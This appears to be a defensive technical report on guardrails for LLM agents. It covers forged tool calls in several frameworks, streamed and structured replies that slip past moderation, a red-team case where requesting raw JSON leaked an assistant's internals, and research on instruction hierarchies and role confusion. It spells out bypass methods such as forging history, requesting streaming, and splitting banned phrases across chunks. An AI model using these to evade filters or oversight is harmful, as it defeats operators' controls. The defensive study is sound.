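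In Pydantic AI, approval still protected a tool when the checks on the model's turn did not, but in ADK an attacker could forge the approval itself. According to trackr.live, ADK 2.5.0 also closed a second route, in which ADK accepted tool calls inside user-written events when resuming a session. Google's score is based on an attacker who needs no privileges, but how hard it is to reach the session history depends on the application.

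In Langroid, a user could run a tool without forging an assistant message, just by typing a correctly formatted tool call into the chat. This worked even for tools registered with `use=False, handle=True`, a setting that only stops Langroid from telling the model to use the tool. According to OSV, developers could reasonably assume that it also stops users from calling the tool. Depending on the tools, a user might be able to read and write files or query a database.

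Langroid already had a function that distinguished users from the model. In OSV's test, that function did not count the user's message as an attempt to call a tool. The code that runs tools ran the call anyway because it never checked the sender.

Researchers Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber reported the AgentCore flaw to AWS, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) credits Ivgi with reporting the ADK flaw. According to trackr.live, there is no public evidence that anyone has used either flaw in a real attack.

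### Why scanning the text isn't enough

A forged tool call can have exactly the same text as a legitimate one. Suppose the museum's agent receives a tool call to refund booking 1042. The refund is legitimate if the model produced the call after checking the booking, but it may be theft if a client invented the call.

A filter that judges tool calls only by their text gives the same label to a genuine call and a forged one with identical text, so it must either allow both or block both. Scanning every role or using a better guard model doesn't help unless the filter also receives evidence of who produced the call.

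In the Langroid case, the forged call was in a user message, so even a filter that read only user messages would have received it. But a request to read a customer's record contains nothing that a content filter would normally block.

A filter may also be in the wrong place. If it runs when the framework contacts the model, or on a gateway between the two, it can't stop a forged call, because the call runs before any request goes to the model. It can check the call only afterwards, if the framework sends the call and its result to the model. A filter in front of the application would receive the forged call in time. It could block obviously harmful arguments, such as the path of a password file, but would still allow the refund.

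### Verifying who produced a call

The most direct solution is for the server to keep the history and accept only the user's new message from the client. Strands Agents recommends this and treats stored history as trusted if only the application can write to it. The server also has to check that the new message is plain text. Trackr.live points out that a field called "prompt" may accept a list of content blocks, including tool calls, unless the code requires a string.

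Keeping history on the server would have prevented the Pydantic AI flaw. Combined with the check for plain text, it would also have prevented the AgentCore flaw. It wouldn't have been enough for Langroid, where the forged call was in the new message, or for ADK if an attacker could write to the stored session.

Some applications need the client to store the conversation. In that case, the server can sign each message the model produces. It computes a short code from the message and a secret key *k*, and sends the code to the client along with the message:

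*s* = MAC(*k*, conversation, position, message).

MAC stands for message authentication code. When the client returns the history, the server computes the code again and rejects the message if the result differs from *s*. A client without the key can't produce a valid code for an invented or altered call. The code also covers the conversation and the position, so the client can't move a genuine call to another conversation or to the end of this one. A valid code doesn't show whether the call has already run, so a client could resend an old history and get a second refund. To prevent this, the server still needs to record which calls it has run.

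A server that keeps such a record can check each call against it without using signatures. When the model produces a tool call, the server stores the conversation, a call identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. It runs a call only if all of these match an entry that it hasn't used yet. This rule would have stopped the forged calls in all four products if it had applied to every route to a tool, including confirmations. The server must compare the arguments, because if it checked only the name and identifier, an attacker could still change the size of a refund. A server that also runs calls that don't come from a model, such as when a user presses a button, needs a separate route for them with its own permission check.

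The record must also be something an attacker can't imitate. ADK's events have an author field as well as a role label, and Google explains that the field can name a particular agent. This is more informative than a role, but someone who can insert a whole event can presumably fill in the author too. trackr.live gives another example, in which two of Vercel's agent packages let any process in a Linux sandbox call tools if its command line contained the path of an approved script. Other code in the sandbox could meet that condition. Vercel fixed both packages in July 2026.

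For Python applications that have to accept message history from clients, Strands Agents recommends removing tool calls from the end of the history. The code has to repeat this until the last message contains no tool calls, because dropping a message that held only a tool call may leave another tool call at the end. Pydantic AI's history cleaning failed for much the same reason.

Removing calls doesn't stop a client from forging tool results. It could add a result that marks booking 1042 as eligible for a refund, and the model might then produce a genuine refund call. The server can use the same kind of record to verify results from tools it ran itself. When a client runs the tool, the server can confirm only that the model requested the call, not that the result is true. The server should treat that result as untrusted input and check anything important itself, such as whether the booking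 qualifies.

A call's provenance also doesn't show that it is safe. If the model follows a prompt injection in a web page, the resulting call still matches the record, because the model did generate it. The best place to check a call's arguments is therefore immediately before the tool runs, where the check covers both genuine and forged calls.

### Testing and monitoring

This flaw needs its own test, because placing a banned word under each role label won't reveal it. For the AgentCore harness, trackr.live suggests sending a harmless request whose last message calls a tool that doesn't exist. The service should reject the request, and its trace should show no attempt to run a tool. On a self-hosted agent, an operator can register a test tool that only returns the word "marmalade" and check that a client can't trigger it without a model turn. The operator should repeat the test for each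 entry point, since Pydantic AI's flaw was in its adapters and ADK's was in its confirmations.

Logs that preserve the order of events can also be used to detect tools that ran without a model call. A search can flag any tool run that doesn't follow a model call in the same turn. trackr.live offers a simpler search that compares the first model call in a trace with the first tool run. It misses a forged call later in the trace, because one genuine model call at the start satisfies the condition. A stricter search would link every tool run to the model output that authorised it.

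Both searches depend on complete logs. If the system records only a sample of events, a model call missing from the log looks like an attack. If the search uses the wrong name for tool events, it finds nothing and the agent appears safe. trackr.live therefore recommends testing the search first on a trace known to contain a tool run.

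## Streaming and structured output

Whether a filter checks a model's reply can depend on the response mode. The client usually chooses this mode in its request, asking for one finished text, a stream of fragments, or data arranged in fields. A filter written for finished text has to join the fragments or extract the text from the fields before it can check the reply.

### Streams that pass unchecked

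In a streamed reply, the server sends each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. In a sample from Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the answer to "What is color?" begins with "Color", " is" and " a", each in its own JSON object. A filter has to extract and join these pieces before it can search for anything longer than a single piece.

When the "Moderate Response" setting is on in MuleSoft's policy for Bedrock Guardrails, MuleSoft's gateway sends each finished reply to Bedrock and returns a 403 error instead of any reply that breaks the rules. But according to MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, streamed replies pass through without moderation even when this setting is on, so the reader sees the whole reply and the policy never detects a violation. MuleSoft's policy for Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, makes the same exception.

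If a call to Bedrock fails, MuleSoft blocks the traffic unless the operator has chosen to fail open. That default doesn't protect streamed replies, because the gateway never sends them to Bedrock and so there is no call to fail. A client that can request streaming can therefore avoid the output check. MuleSoft adds a header to moderated traffic that reads "allow" or "reject", but on a streamed reply an "allow" could refer only to the prompt. An operator who needs the output check should reject streaming requests or use another filter for them.

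Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* also uses Bedrock and buffers a configurable number of response tokens, so Bedrock itself doesn't prevent a gateway from checking streamed replies. The Bifrost gateway collects the stream until the reply is complete. MuleSoft also has a "Moderate Streaming Response" setting in a policy for agent traffic.

NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails handles a missing setting more safely. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, if the operator has configured output checks but hasn't enabled them for streaming, a program that requests a stream gets an error rather than unchecked output.

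### A phrase split across two fragments

Suppose an operator bans the phrase "orange marmalade" and the model writes "Serve it with orange marmalade on toast." The reply arrives in two fragments. One filter checks each fragment alone, and another checks each fragment together with the 15 characters before it.

| New fragment | Fragment alone | Fragment with the previous 15 characters |
|---|---|---|
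| "Serve it with orange" | No match | No match |
| " marmalade on toast." | No match | Match in " it with orange marmalade on toast." |

The phrase has 16 characters, so at most 15 of them can be in earlier fragments. In general, a filter needs to carry over at least *L* − 1 characters to catch every split of a phrase of length *L*.

A window longer than the phrase catches it in this example, but length alone is not enough if the phrase falls on the boundary between two windows. If windows of *W* characters don't overlap, and the phrase is equally likely to start at any position, the probability that a boundary cuts it is

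(*L* − 1) / *W*.

For "orange marmalade", that is 30% with windows of 50 characters and 0.15% with windows of 10,000.

AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists 50 characters as the default interval between guardrail checks for Bedrock agents. Its example of a much shorter interval splits "Hello, I am an agent" into pieces of about three characters, ending with " Age" and "nt". A filter that read each piece alone would miss the word "agent".

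Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway, uses a 10,000-character window by default, and its windows don't overlap unless the operator sets an overlap. Few replies are long enough for this to matter at the default size, but an operator who chooses a smaller window should also set an overlap.

NeMo Guardrails checks chunks of 200 tokens by default and carries over 50 tokens from the previous chunk, so it can recognise any phrase of up to 51 tokens, wherever the boundary falls. This overlap may be too short when the meaning of a sentence depends on something much earlier. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that smaller chunks can miss violations that span several chunks, and suggests 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context.

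It isn't always clear whether a product joins fragments. LiteLLM describes its built-in filter as checking "each chunk" of a stream, but also shows it masking email addresses. An address usually takes several tokens, so the filter would have to join them to recognise it. Operators can test this by splitting a dummy value across chunks. The code of an open-source firewall on Docs.rs includes a test that does this with a credit card number split between two chunks.

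### What the reader has already seen

A filter that joins fragments can still find a violation too late. In the marmalade example, it finds the phrase only when the second fragment arrives, and by then the reader may have seen "Serve it with orange". To keep any part of the phrase off the screen, the filter would have to hold back the last 15 characters until more text arrived.

A filter that judges meaning needs more text than one that looks for a phrase, so it delays a streamed reply longer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, the guardrail checks each part of the reply before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, it releases the text immediately and checks it in the background. DefenseClaw, a proxy from Cisco that inspects model traffic, combines the two.

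| Product and mode | Text it holds for checking | What the reader may have seen when it finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Azure API Management | A window of text | Text from before that window |
| Bedrock, synchronous | One or more chunks | Earlier chunks that passed the check |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | None | Everything sent before the scan finished, including the violation |
| Azure OpenAI, default | A buffered chunk | Earlier chunks that passed the check |
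| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous | None | The violation and up to about 1,000 characters around it |
| NeMo Guardrails, default | None before release | The whole chunk that contains the violation |
| DefenseClaw, action mode | The first 1,024 bytes | About 500 characters since the last scan, or the whole reply if only the final check finds it |

The first row is somewhat uncertain because of Microsoft's wording. Azure API Management buffers the stream in a sliding window and stops forwarding "further events" after a violation, but part of the window may already have been sent by then. API Management also doesn't return its usual 403 error in this case, so an application may mistake the shortened reply for a complete one.

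In one of Microsoft's examples of asynchronous filtering, a user asks for song lyrics. The filter's signal covers characters 65 to 1,056, so the reader may have seen nearly a thousand characters before the signal arrives. Microsoft recommends that the application remove flagged text from the screen. This works only if the developer controls the display, and it can't undo anything that another program has already done with the text.

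Bedrock's asynchronous mode doesn't support masking personal data. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* shows that the caller can set the mode in the request. An operator who forwards client requests should therefore set it on the server, or a client could choose to receive text before the guardrail checks it.

DefenseClaw uses lighter checks while a reply streams. It searches the first 1,024 bytes for known patterns before releasing them, then searches again whenever the text has grown by at least 500 characters. Cisco doesn't use a language model as a judge at this stage because a model would be too slow. The proxy holds back tool calls until they pass their own check, which matters because an application may act on a call immediately.

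When the reply is complete, DefenseClaw runs its regular inspection on the full text. By then the reader has usually seen most of it, but the application can still keep the reply out of later requests. According to Cisco, checks on replies use only fixed rules by default, and judging the text's meaning requires extra configuration. The proxy is off by default, and when an operator turns it on, it starts in a mode that records violations without blocking them.

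### The cost in delay

If a filter holds *c* tokens for each check, the model produces *v* tokens per second and a check takes *t* seconds, the first text appears after about

*c* / *v* + *t* seconds.

The table assumes a reply of 1,000 tokens, a speed of 50 tokens per second and checks that take half a second. The three smaller chunk sizes come from NVIDIA's sample configurations, but the table assumes that each chunk is checked before it is released.

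| Tokens per check | Wait for the first text | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 seconds | 20 |
| 200 | 4.5 seconds | 5 |
| 300 | 6.5 seconds | 4 |
| 1,000 (the whole reply) | 20.5 seconds | 1 |

If the model keeps generating text during the checks, the reply finishes only about half a second late in every row. The main drawback is the wait at the beginning, which streaming is meant to avoid. Smaller chunks shorten this wait but require more checks. Any overlap between chunks also increases the amount of text the filter processes, by about 25% for a 50-token overlap on 200-token chunks.

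On several endpoints, F5's filter collects the entire stream and returns one finished reply, even if the client asked for streaming. This is the simplest way to reuse a filter written for finished text. The client has to wait for the whole reply, but that delay may be acceptable when replies are short.

Drupal's *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time* proposes holding back only suspicious passages. The filter would begin buffering at a start pattern and end at a stop pattern. To block the banned phrase "orange marmalade", it could start buffering at "orange" and wait for the next word, then release "orange juice" after a brief pause but withhold "orange marmalade". The method suits violations with a recognisable beginning, such as a card number, but not harmful advice that could start with any word.

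### A request for another format

A user can also ask for a different format in an ordinary message. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a red-team exercise in which the security company Quarkslab attacked a customer's support assistant, with authorisation, to find weaknesses. The assistant was built with the open-source framework LangChain and was not yet in production. Its safeguard was an instruction in the system prompt rather than a separate filter on the replies.

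Quarkslab made more than 200 attempts to extract internal data from the assistant. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself, and all failed. The testers then asked for raw JSON instead of prose, and attempt 131 succeeded. They eventually obtained the names of the system's agents, its tool calls and their arguments, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures for support staff. The assistant never revealed its system prompt.

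El Yadini reproduced the attack in a simplified replica with invented data. The replica used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab didn't know which model the customer's assistant ran on. The replica shows how the leak works but not how often such requests succeed.

El Yadini argues that a guardrail in the system prompt checks the question but not the answer, and that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. The case for an output filter is strong because it can recognise an internal document in the reply however the user asked for it. But the filter needs suitable rules. A filter for hate or violence would let through a list of tool names, so the operator would have to define which internal names and fields must never reach a customer.

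Besides using a filter, an application can guard against leaks by keeping internal data away from the model or by removing fields that the user doesn't need before the server sends the reply. These measures don't depend on recognising a leak, so they are worth combining with a filter.

### What a schema guarantees

Structured output, one of Anthropic's replacements for prefill, constrains the model directly instead of asking for a format in words. *「請回傳 JSON」只是請求，不是保證* (AI醬, 2026), a Chinese-language article, explains how it works. The developer supplies a schema listing the fields and their types. The API turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step, blocks tokens that would break the grammar.

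A schema controls the form of the reply but does little to limit its content. Eric (2026) points out in *輸出端防禦* that a "summary" field can contain a valid string that is also code a web browser would run. A note that reads "orange marmalade" also satisfies any schema that requires text.

Structured output can split a banned phrase across fields, much as streaming can split it across fragments. If a filter bans "orange marmalade", a field containing "orange" and another containing "marmalade" will each pass, but an application that prints them side by side will display the phrase. Filters should therefore check both the separate fields and the text as the application will display it.

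A filter that parses JSON also needs a rule for replies it can't parse. According to AI醬, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses to answer or reaches its length limit. If the filter fails open, these replies go out unchecked.

Structured replies often go to a program rather than a person. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives the example of a chatbot whose unvalidated reply shuts down another component. Praetorian treats model-filled form fields as output channels, like chat messages. It recommends checking that each field contains the right kind of data, such as a valid address in an email field. This check would stop many leaks into the email field, but a free-text field still needs a content filter.

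### Schemas, tool arguments and reasoning

Many filters check the text in only one field. WSO2's content safety policy lets the operator choose which field to check, such as the text of the assistant's message. With that setting, the filter doesn't check tool arguments, which are in a different field. If the operator doesn't choose a field, the policy checks the entire payload as one string. This covers more text, but JSON can represent a character by a code, so a word filter may need to decode the payload first.

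LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes an integration that checks the text of requests and replies, and the arguments of tool calls that the model generates, but not tool schemas or descriptions. An attached Bedrock guardrail skips tool-call arguments too. LiteLLM's built-in filter can match even an argument's name, which an operator could easily overlook because the name looks like part of the format.

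If the client writes the schema for a reply, the schema needs a check too. If a field allows only the value "orange marmalade", the model has to write that phrase even if no message contains it. A filter that reads the schema can reject the request, while one that reads only the reply has to find the phrase in the field. AI醬 notes that the model may capitalise an allowed value differently from the schema, so either filter should ignore capitalisation.

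Reasoning text may also need its own rule. A rule that covers only the final answer would miss harmful content in the reasoning, where some models in the prefill tests produced it. This matters most if the application displays the reasoning or passes it to another program. NeMo Guardrails stores a reply's reasoning in a separate variable, bot_thinking, and NVIDIA shows how operators can write rules that use it.

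An operator can test each of these fields by having the model write the banned phrase in it, with streaming off and then on. For streamed replies, the test should record what the client receives before the block, because the filter's log may show only that it found the phrase.

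## How models treat role labels

Developers train many models to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results. This training makes a model less likely to follow a command hidden in a web page, but doesn't rule it out. Operators therefore still have reason to filter tool results, even though checking every role takes time and money. The training also doesn't protect against a client who writes the system message.

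### The instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy ranks message roles to determine which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. The idea comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which compares a language model to an operating system. An operating system gives ordinary programs fewer rights than its core, the kernel. Language models at the time treated every instruction as if it came from the kernel, so a stranger's text could have as much power as the developer's. The paper proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source. Its ranking had three levels (system, user and tool), and OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user.

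Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule mathematically. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting from the top. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set contains any replies, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

Suppose the system message bans the word "marmalade", the user asks for a breakfast recipe, and a web page fetched by a tool contains an instruction to mention marmalade. The system message rules out every reply containing the word, and the user's request narrows the rest to breakfast recipes, so the model should ignore the web page's instruction.

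Without the ban, the web page's instruction doesn't conflict with any other instruction, so a model that applied the formula literally would follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec handles this case separately by giving tool messages no authority by default.

The model also has to work out whether a message contains an instruction. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and a tool returns an email. The email could simply provide information or imply a request to share those details, depending on the rest of the conversation.

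### What training has achieved

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the hierarchy more reliably. Each training task contains an instruction from a higher role, such as a rule to answer only "yes" or "no", and a short program that checks whether the reply obeys it. A second model writes a conflicting message for a lower role, tries it on the model in training and revises it, so the attacks become harder as the model improves. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

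| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user messages | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

The perfect score on prompt injection comes from a fixed set of attacks, and people who could revise their attacks still sometimes succeeded. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 workers and offered bounties, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, split among those who succeeded. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33).

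Adding an output monitor reduced the success rate to 7.1%. The monitor is a second copy of the model that reads the whole conversation and judges whether the reply follows the hierarchy. The lowest success rate thus came from combining training with output filtering. This figure doesn't measure how many acceptable replies the monitor would have blocked. On fixed attacks, several added safeguards gave the trained model little extra robustness relative to how much they reduced its usefulness, and some made it less robust.

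OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the trained version as an internal model, so the models that operators use may not perform as well.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports much weaker results for a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B. After training, the model handled 84% of tool-use tasks correctly when all the instructions agreed, but only 39% when they conflicted. Before training, it had handled 33% of the conflicting tasks with a hint about the hierarchy in its prompt. The training data contained no tool messages, so training directly on such conflicts might do better.

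Even a model that followed role labels perfectly would have too few of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that the administrators and ordinary members of a group chat all share the user role. A company's own stock database and a stranger's web page also both arrive as tool results. One response is to train on more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, which creates 10 pairs of levels that can conflict, while twelve levels would create 66.

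Zhang and colleagues instead put a privilege number next to each instruction in the text. On 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels, even leading models got only about 40% right. The scoring was strict, since a single wrong choice failed the whole task, but none of the conflicts was disguised as an attack. Changing only the format of the numbers lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. All the conflicts were within a single message, so the test measures how models handle finer labels, not roles.

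### How researchers measured role perception

A model that ignores a command in a web page may have recognised the page as tool output, or it may have recognised a familiar attack. Only recognising tool output would protect it against an attack it has never seen. Test scores don't show which of these happened, so Ye and colleagues examined the models' internals.

They took 250 neutral passages of web text for each model and placed every passage between the markers that the chat template uses for each role. They counted the model's private reasoning as a fifth role, alongside system, user, assistant and tool. They then trained a linear probe on the model's activations, as Fomin did to detect attacks, but had it predict the role. The wording was the same under every role, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For a token *t* with activation *h*ₜ, the probe gives a score that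 Ye and colleagues call Userness:

Userness(*t*) = *P*(user | *h*ₜ).

Toolness, Systemness and the other scores work the same way. A score of 100% means the token's activation looks exactly like that of neutral text between that role's markers.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to 200 real conversations. They measured the Userness of the users' text with the correct markers, then again with the entire conversation placed between tool markers. This imitates an injection, in which text that sounds like a user arrives in a tool result. If the markers determined how the model represents a passage, Userness should have fallen to about zero.

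| Model | Userness with user markers | Userness with tool markers | Toolness with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the markers lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points, so style mattered far more than the markers in all four models. Text that sounded like an assistant's reply was even more strongly associated with its original role, scoring 85 to 98% Assistantness when placed between tool markers.

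Ye and colleagues found that position mattered most for system text. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the very beginning of a conversation scored close to 100% Systemness, while a correctly marked system prompt inserted 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

### How well the measure predicts failures

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent built on gpt-oss-20b follow the same injected command, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Ye and colleagues measured Userness before the model generated any text. In a regression that controlled for the kind of wording around the command, Userness had a coefficient of 6.01, so an increase of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (*e*^0.6).

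The scores also helped predict ordinary failures. Ye and colleagues gave the model 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflicted. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted, with an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance), whether the model would follow the user's instruction over the system's. Prompt length alone had an AUC of 0.59.

These results make role confusion a plausible cause of successful injections, but they don't prove it. The wording around a command might raise Userness and separately make the command easier to notice on a crowded page. The regression makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. An AUC of 0.74 also leaves many failures unexplained, and a linear probe could miss role information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

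Role markers clearly have some effect. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that changing only the role under which a false statement appeared, such as "5 × 16 = 96", changed whether models explicitly flagged the error. Still, Ye and colleagues' work is a good reason not to rely on models to distinguish privileged text from untrusted text as a security measure. Willison (2026), a blogger who writes about prompt injection, takes that work as confirmation that models can't make this distinction, but four models are too few to support that conclusion.

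### Why tool messages need a filter

A model can follow instructions in a tool message even though the tool role has low authority. If a filter skips tool results, as an attached Bedrock guardrail does, the model's training is the only defence against a command in a web page. The model may ignore one version of the command and follow another that sounds more like a user's request.

A system prompt instruction to disregard commands in web pages may help, but it depends on the same training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can give a user's request more weight than the system instruction that should override it. If a command in a tool result resembles a user's request, it could presumably have the same effect.

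A filter can identify tool results more reliably than the model can, because it can read the request before the chat template turns the messages into one text. At that stage, the structure of the request shows which text a tool returned, however that text is worded, so the operator can apply a stricter rule to tool results than to user messages. "Send me the report" is a normal request from a user, but an instruction telling an AI system to send one is suspicious in a tool result that lists a museum's opening hours. The filter should therefore check every role and keep the role labels.

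The label has to reflect where the text came from, not just the role name. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) ranks Anthropic's tool-result blocks at the tool level even though they arrive inside user messages. A filter that applied its more lenient user rule to the whole message would treat a web page returned by a tool as the user's own words.

Organisations that host their own models may eventually be able to compare a passage's actual role with the role the probe detects, and flag a mismatch before the model replies. Ye and colleagues suggest this approach but list it as an open question, so it isn't yet a tested defence.

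### Why system messages need a filter

Unfiltered system messages are dangerous because a model that follows the role hierarchy correctly gives them priority over user messages. *When Context Gets Root* classes system prompts and developer instructions as text that can constrain an ordinary user's task. If a client with an API key can write that text, a filter that skips system messages leaves the most influential part of the client's request unchecked.

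Training models to follow system messages more closely can make this problem worse. With a safety policy in the system message, OpenAI's trained model gave unsafe replies in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the original GPT-5 Mini. This helps if the operator writes the policy, but a client who writes the system message can omit the policy or replace it with a permissive one, which the trained model may be more likely to follow. Refusal training may still stop a harmful request, but Ackerman and Panickssery noted that models get little training in refusing requests in system messages.

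A provider can reduce the risk by placing its own system message above anything a client can write, as OpenAI does with its separate developer role. But training didn't improve how the model handles conflicts between system and developer messages, and it still failed to put the system message first in 14% of the test conversations. These conversations came from people trying to break earlier OpenAI models, so the rate in normal use is probably lower.

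Checking only messages labelled "system" wouldn't be enough either. In gpt-oss-20b, a probe of the model's activations classified the beginning of the conversation as system text regardless of its markers. The model might therefore treat a user message in that position somewhat like a system message, but Ye and colleagues didn't measure whether it obeyed the text in this test.

### Whether the findings apply to newer models

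Ye and colleagues probed four open-weight models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The link between Userness and successful injections and the finding about position come only from gpt-oss-20b. Outside researchers can't repeat the measurements on closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude, because the probes require access to a model's activations.

The evidence from newer models is indirect. In a later account of their work, from June 2026, Ye and colleagues write that leading closed models now resist most of the team's attacks. They think these models have learned to distrust suspicious text rather than recognise its role, but they offer no probe measurements. They also cite a May 2026 paper in which a set of automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4.

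*Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and three other models with misleading statements. Putting a plain-text label such as "Instruction:" or "Example:" before a statement changed how often the models adopted it, by 56 to 84 percentage points between the most and least effective labels. Ordinary text that anyone can type therefore still has a large influence on how newer models use what they read. The study didn't test these labels against real role markers, so it doesn't show which has the stronger effect.

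*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) comes closest to repeating the probe measurements. It trained similar probes on newer Qwen and Gemma models, and their scores gave some information about attacks, with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.82. The paper calls this test exploratory, and it measured the Systemness of text in user messages, not the Userness of tool results.

Operators can test how the model they use treats role labels by putting a harmless instruction to say "marmalade" in a tool result, writing it in several styles, and counting how often the model obeys. They can then repeat the test with the instruction in the system message. If the model obeys even one version in the tool result, its training can't replace a filter there. Even if it ignores them all, an attacker may still find a wording that the operator didn't try.

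## Checking every role at the transport layer

A model's training can't replace a filter for any role, so the filter has to run where text from every role is present. This is the point just before the application sends the request to the model, when it has already added its system prompt, the saved history and the latest tool results. Transport-layer enforcement means checking the complete request at this point and the complete response when it returns.

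The term "transport layer" here doesn't refer to the transport layer of a computer network, where protocols such as TCP carry bytes between programs. TCP doesn't distinguish between message roles, and the bytes sent to a model provider are usually encrypted. A network firewall can block a connection to a provider, but it can't identify a tool result inside that connection.

### Complete mediation

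In the 1970s, researchers working on shared computers formulated the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. The rule also applies during startup, recovery and maintenance, and the system must reliably identify the source of each request. For a chat API, this means checking every piece of text sent to or from the model.

A reference monitor is a component that must check every access, resist tampering and be simple enough for people to verify. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a design along these lines to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson treated security as a question of completeness, because a malicious user can exploit any missing control. A filter that reads only user messages is incomplete, even if it reads those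 messages accurately.

Anderson also warned that a system has little chance of becoming secure if security wasn't part of its original design. A filter in front of a language model is a late addition. It can check all the text, but it can't change what the model does with an instruction that passes.

### The procedure

In outline, a complete check works like this:

```
format = identify(request)
if format is unknown: block

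parts = parse(request, format)
if any role, field or content type is unknown: block

for each part in parts:
    part.source = find_source(part, caller)
    if risk(part, context = parts) > limit(part.role, part.source): block

reply = send(rebuild(parts, format))

for each piece of reply, in every response mode:
    if risk(piece, context = parts + earlier pieces) > limit(reply): block
    release(piece)

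on any error or timeout: block
```

The filter must first identify the request's format, because each API puts text in different fields. Apache APISIX recognises a request in OpenAI's Responses format by its input field and a URL ending in /v1/responses. At any other URL, APISIX would treat the same request as one for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text for search), which also has an input field. The plugin reads an embeddings input that is a single string, but not an array of strings, so a conversation sent as an array would probably go unchecked. It is safer for the operator to declare one format for each URL and reject any request that doesn't fit.

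Next, the filter parses every field that can carry text. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, which connects outside filters to the gateway, can send a filter the extracted texts, images, tool definitions, tool calls and the message list with its roles. It also works on endpoints without chat roles, such as image generation and audio transcription. Some built-in tools have a type and settings but no function description, so a parser that expects a function in every tool definition would fail on them.

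A text filter can't read an attached photograph of a page, so the operator needs a filter that accepts images or software that extracts the text first. Checking a web address or file identifier doesn't check the file it points to, but the gateway can fetch the file, check it and send the provider that same copy.

The parser should block any role, field or content type it doesn't recognise. This follows another long-standing security principle, to allow only what a rule permits. LiteLLM's sample filter breaks this principle in a small way. It searches tool-call arguments for suspicious file paths, but if the arguments aren't valid JSON, it skips the search instead of blocking the call as a strict filter would.

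A filter also can't reject a field it never receives. By default, LiteLLM gives the filter a message list in OpenAI's format, which may leave out fields and content blocks that the format doesn't define. The forward_messages_as_sent setting passes the list on as the client wrote it. If the parser rejects unknown fields, new API features will fail until someone updates it. Logging unknown fields for a week or two before blocking them should reveal most of the legitimate ones.

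The filter then records where each part came from. For tool calls, it can use the signatures or server records that protect against forged history. NeuralTrust, which makes a filter that plugs into LiteLLM, says the user names its filter normally receives are unverified, because anyone with a gateway key can enter any name. The filter can instead accept a signed token from the chat interface Open WebUI and ignore every name without a valid signature. Operators should apply a more lenient rule only when a signature or server record verifies the source.

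The filter can apply a different limit to each role, but it should check every role. An operator might tolerate the word "malware" in a help desk's system prompt and still block a tool result that addresses an AI system directly. Clients shouldn't be able to change these rules. TrueFoundry's gateway checks all messages by default, but a request header can restrict the check to the last message. An operator who wants the full check should remove that header from incoming requests.

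The gateway must also send exactly what the filter checked. MuleSoft's policy for Bedrock extracts the user prompt, has Bedrock check it and then forwards the original request, including everything it didn't extract. Even a filter that parses the whole request can read it differently from the provider. For example, a JSON object can contain the same field twice, and some programs keep the first value while others keep the last. Rebuilding the request from the checked parts removes this ambiguity.

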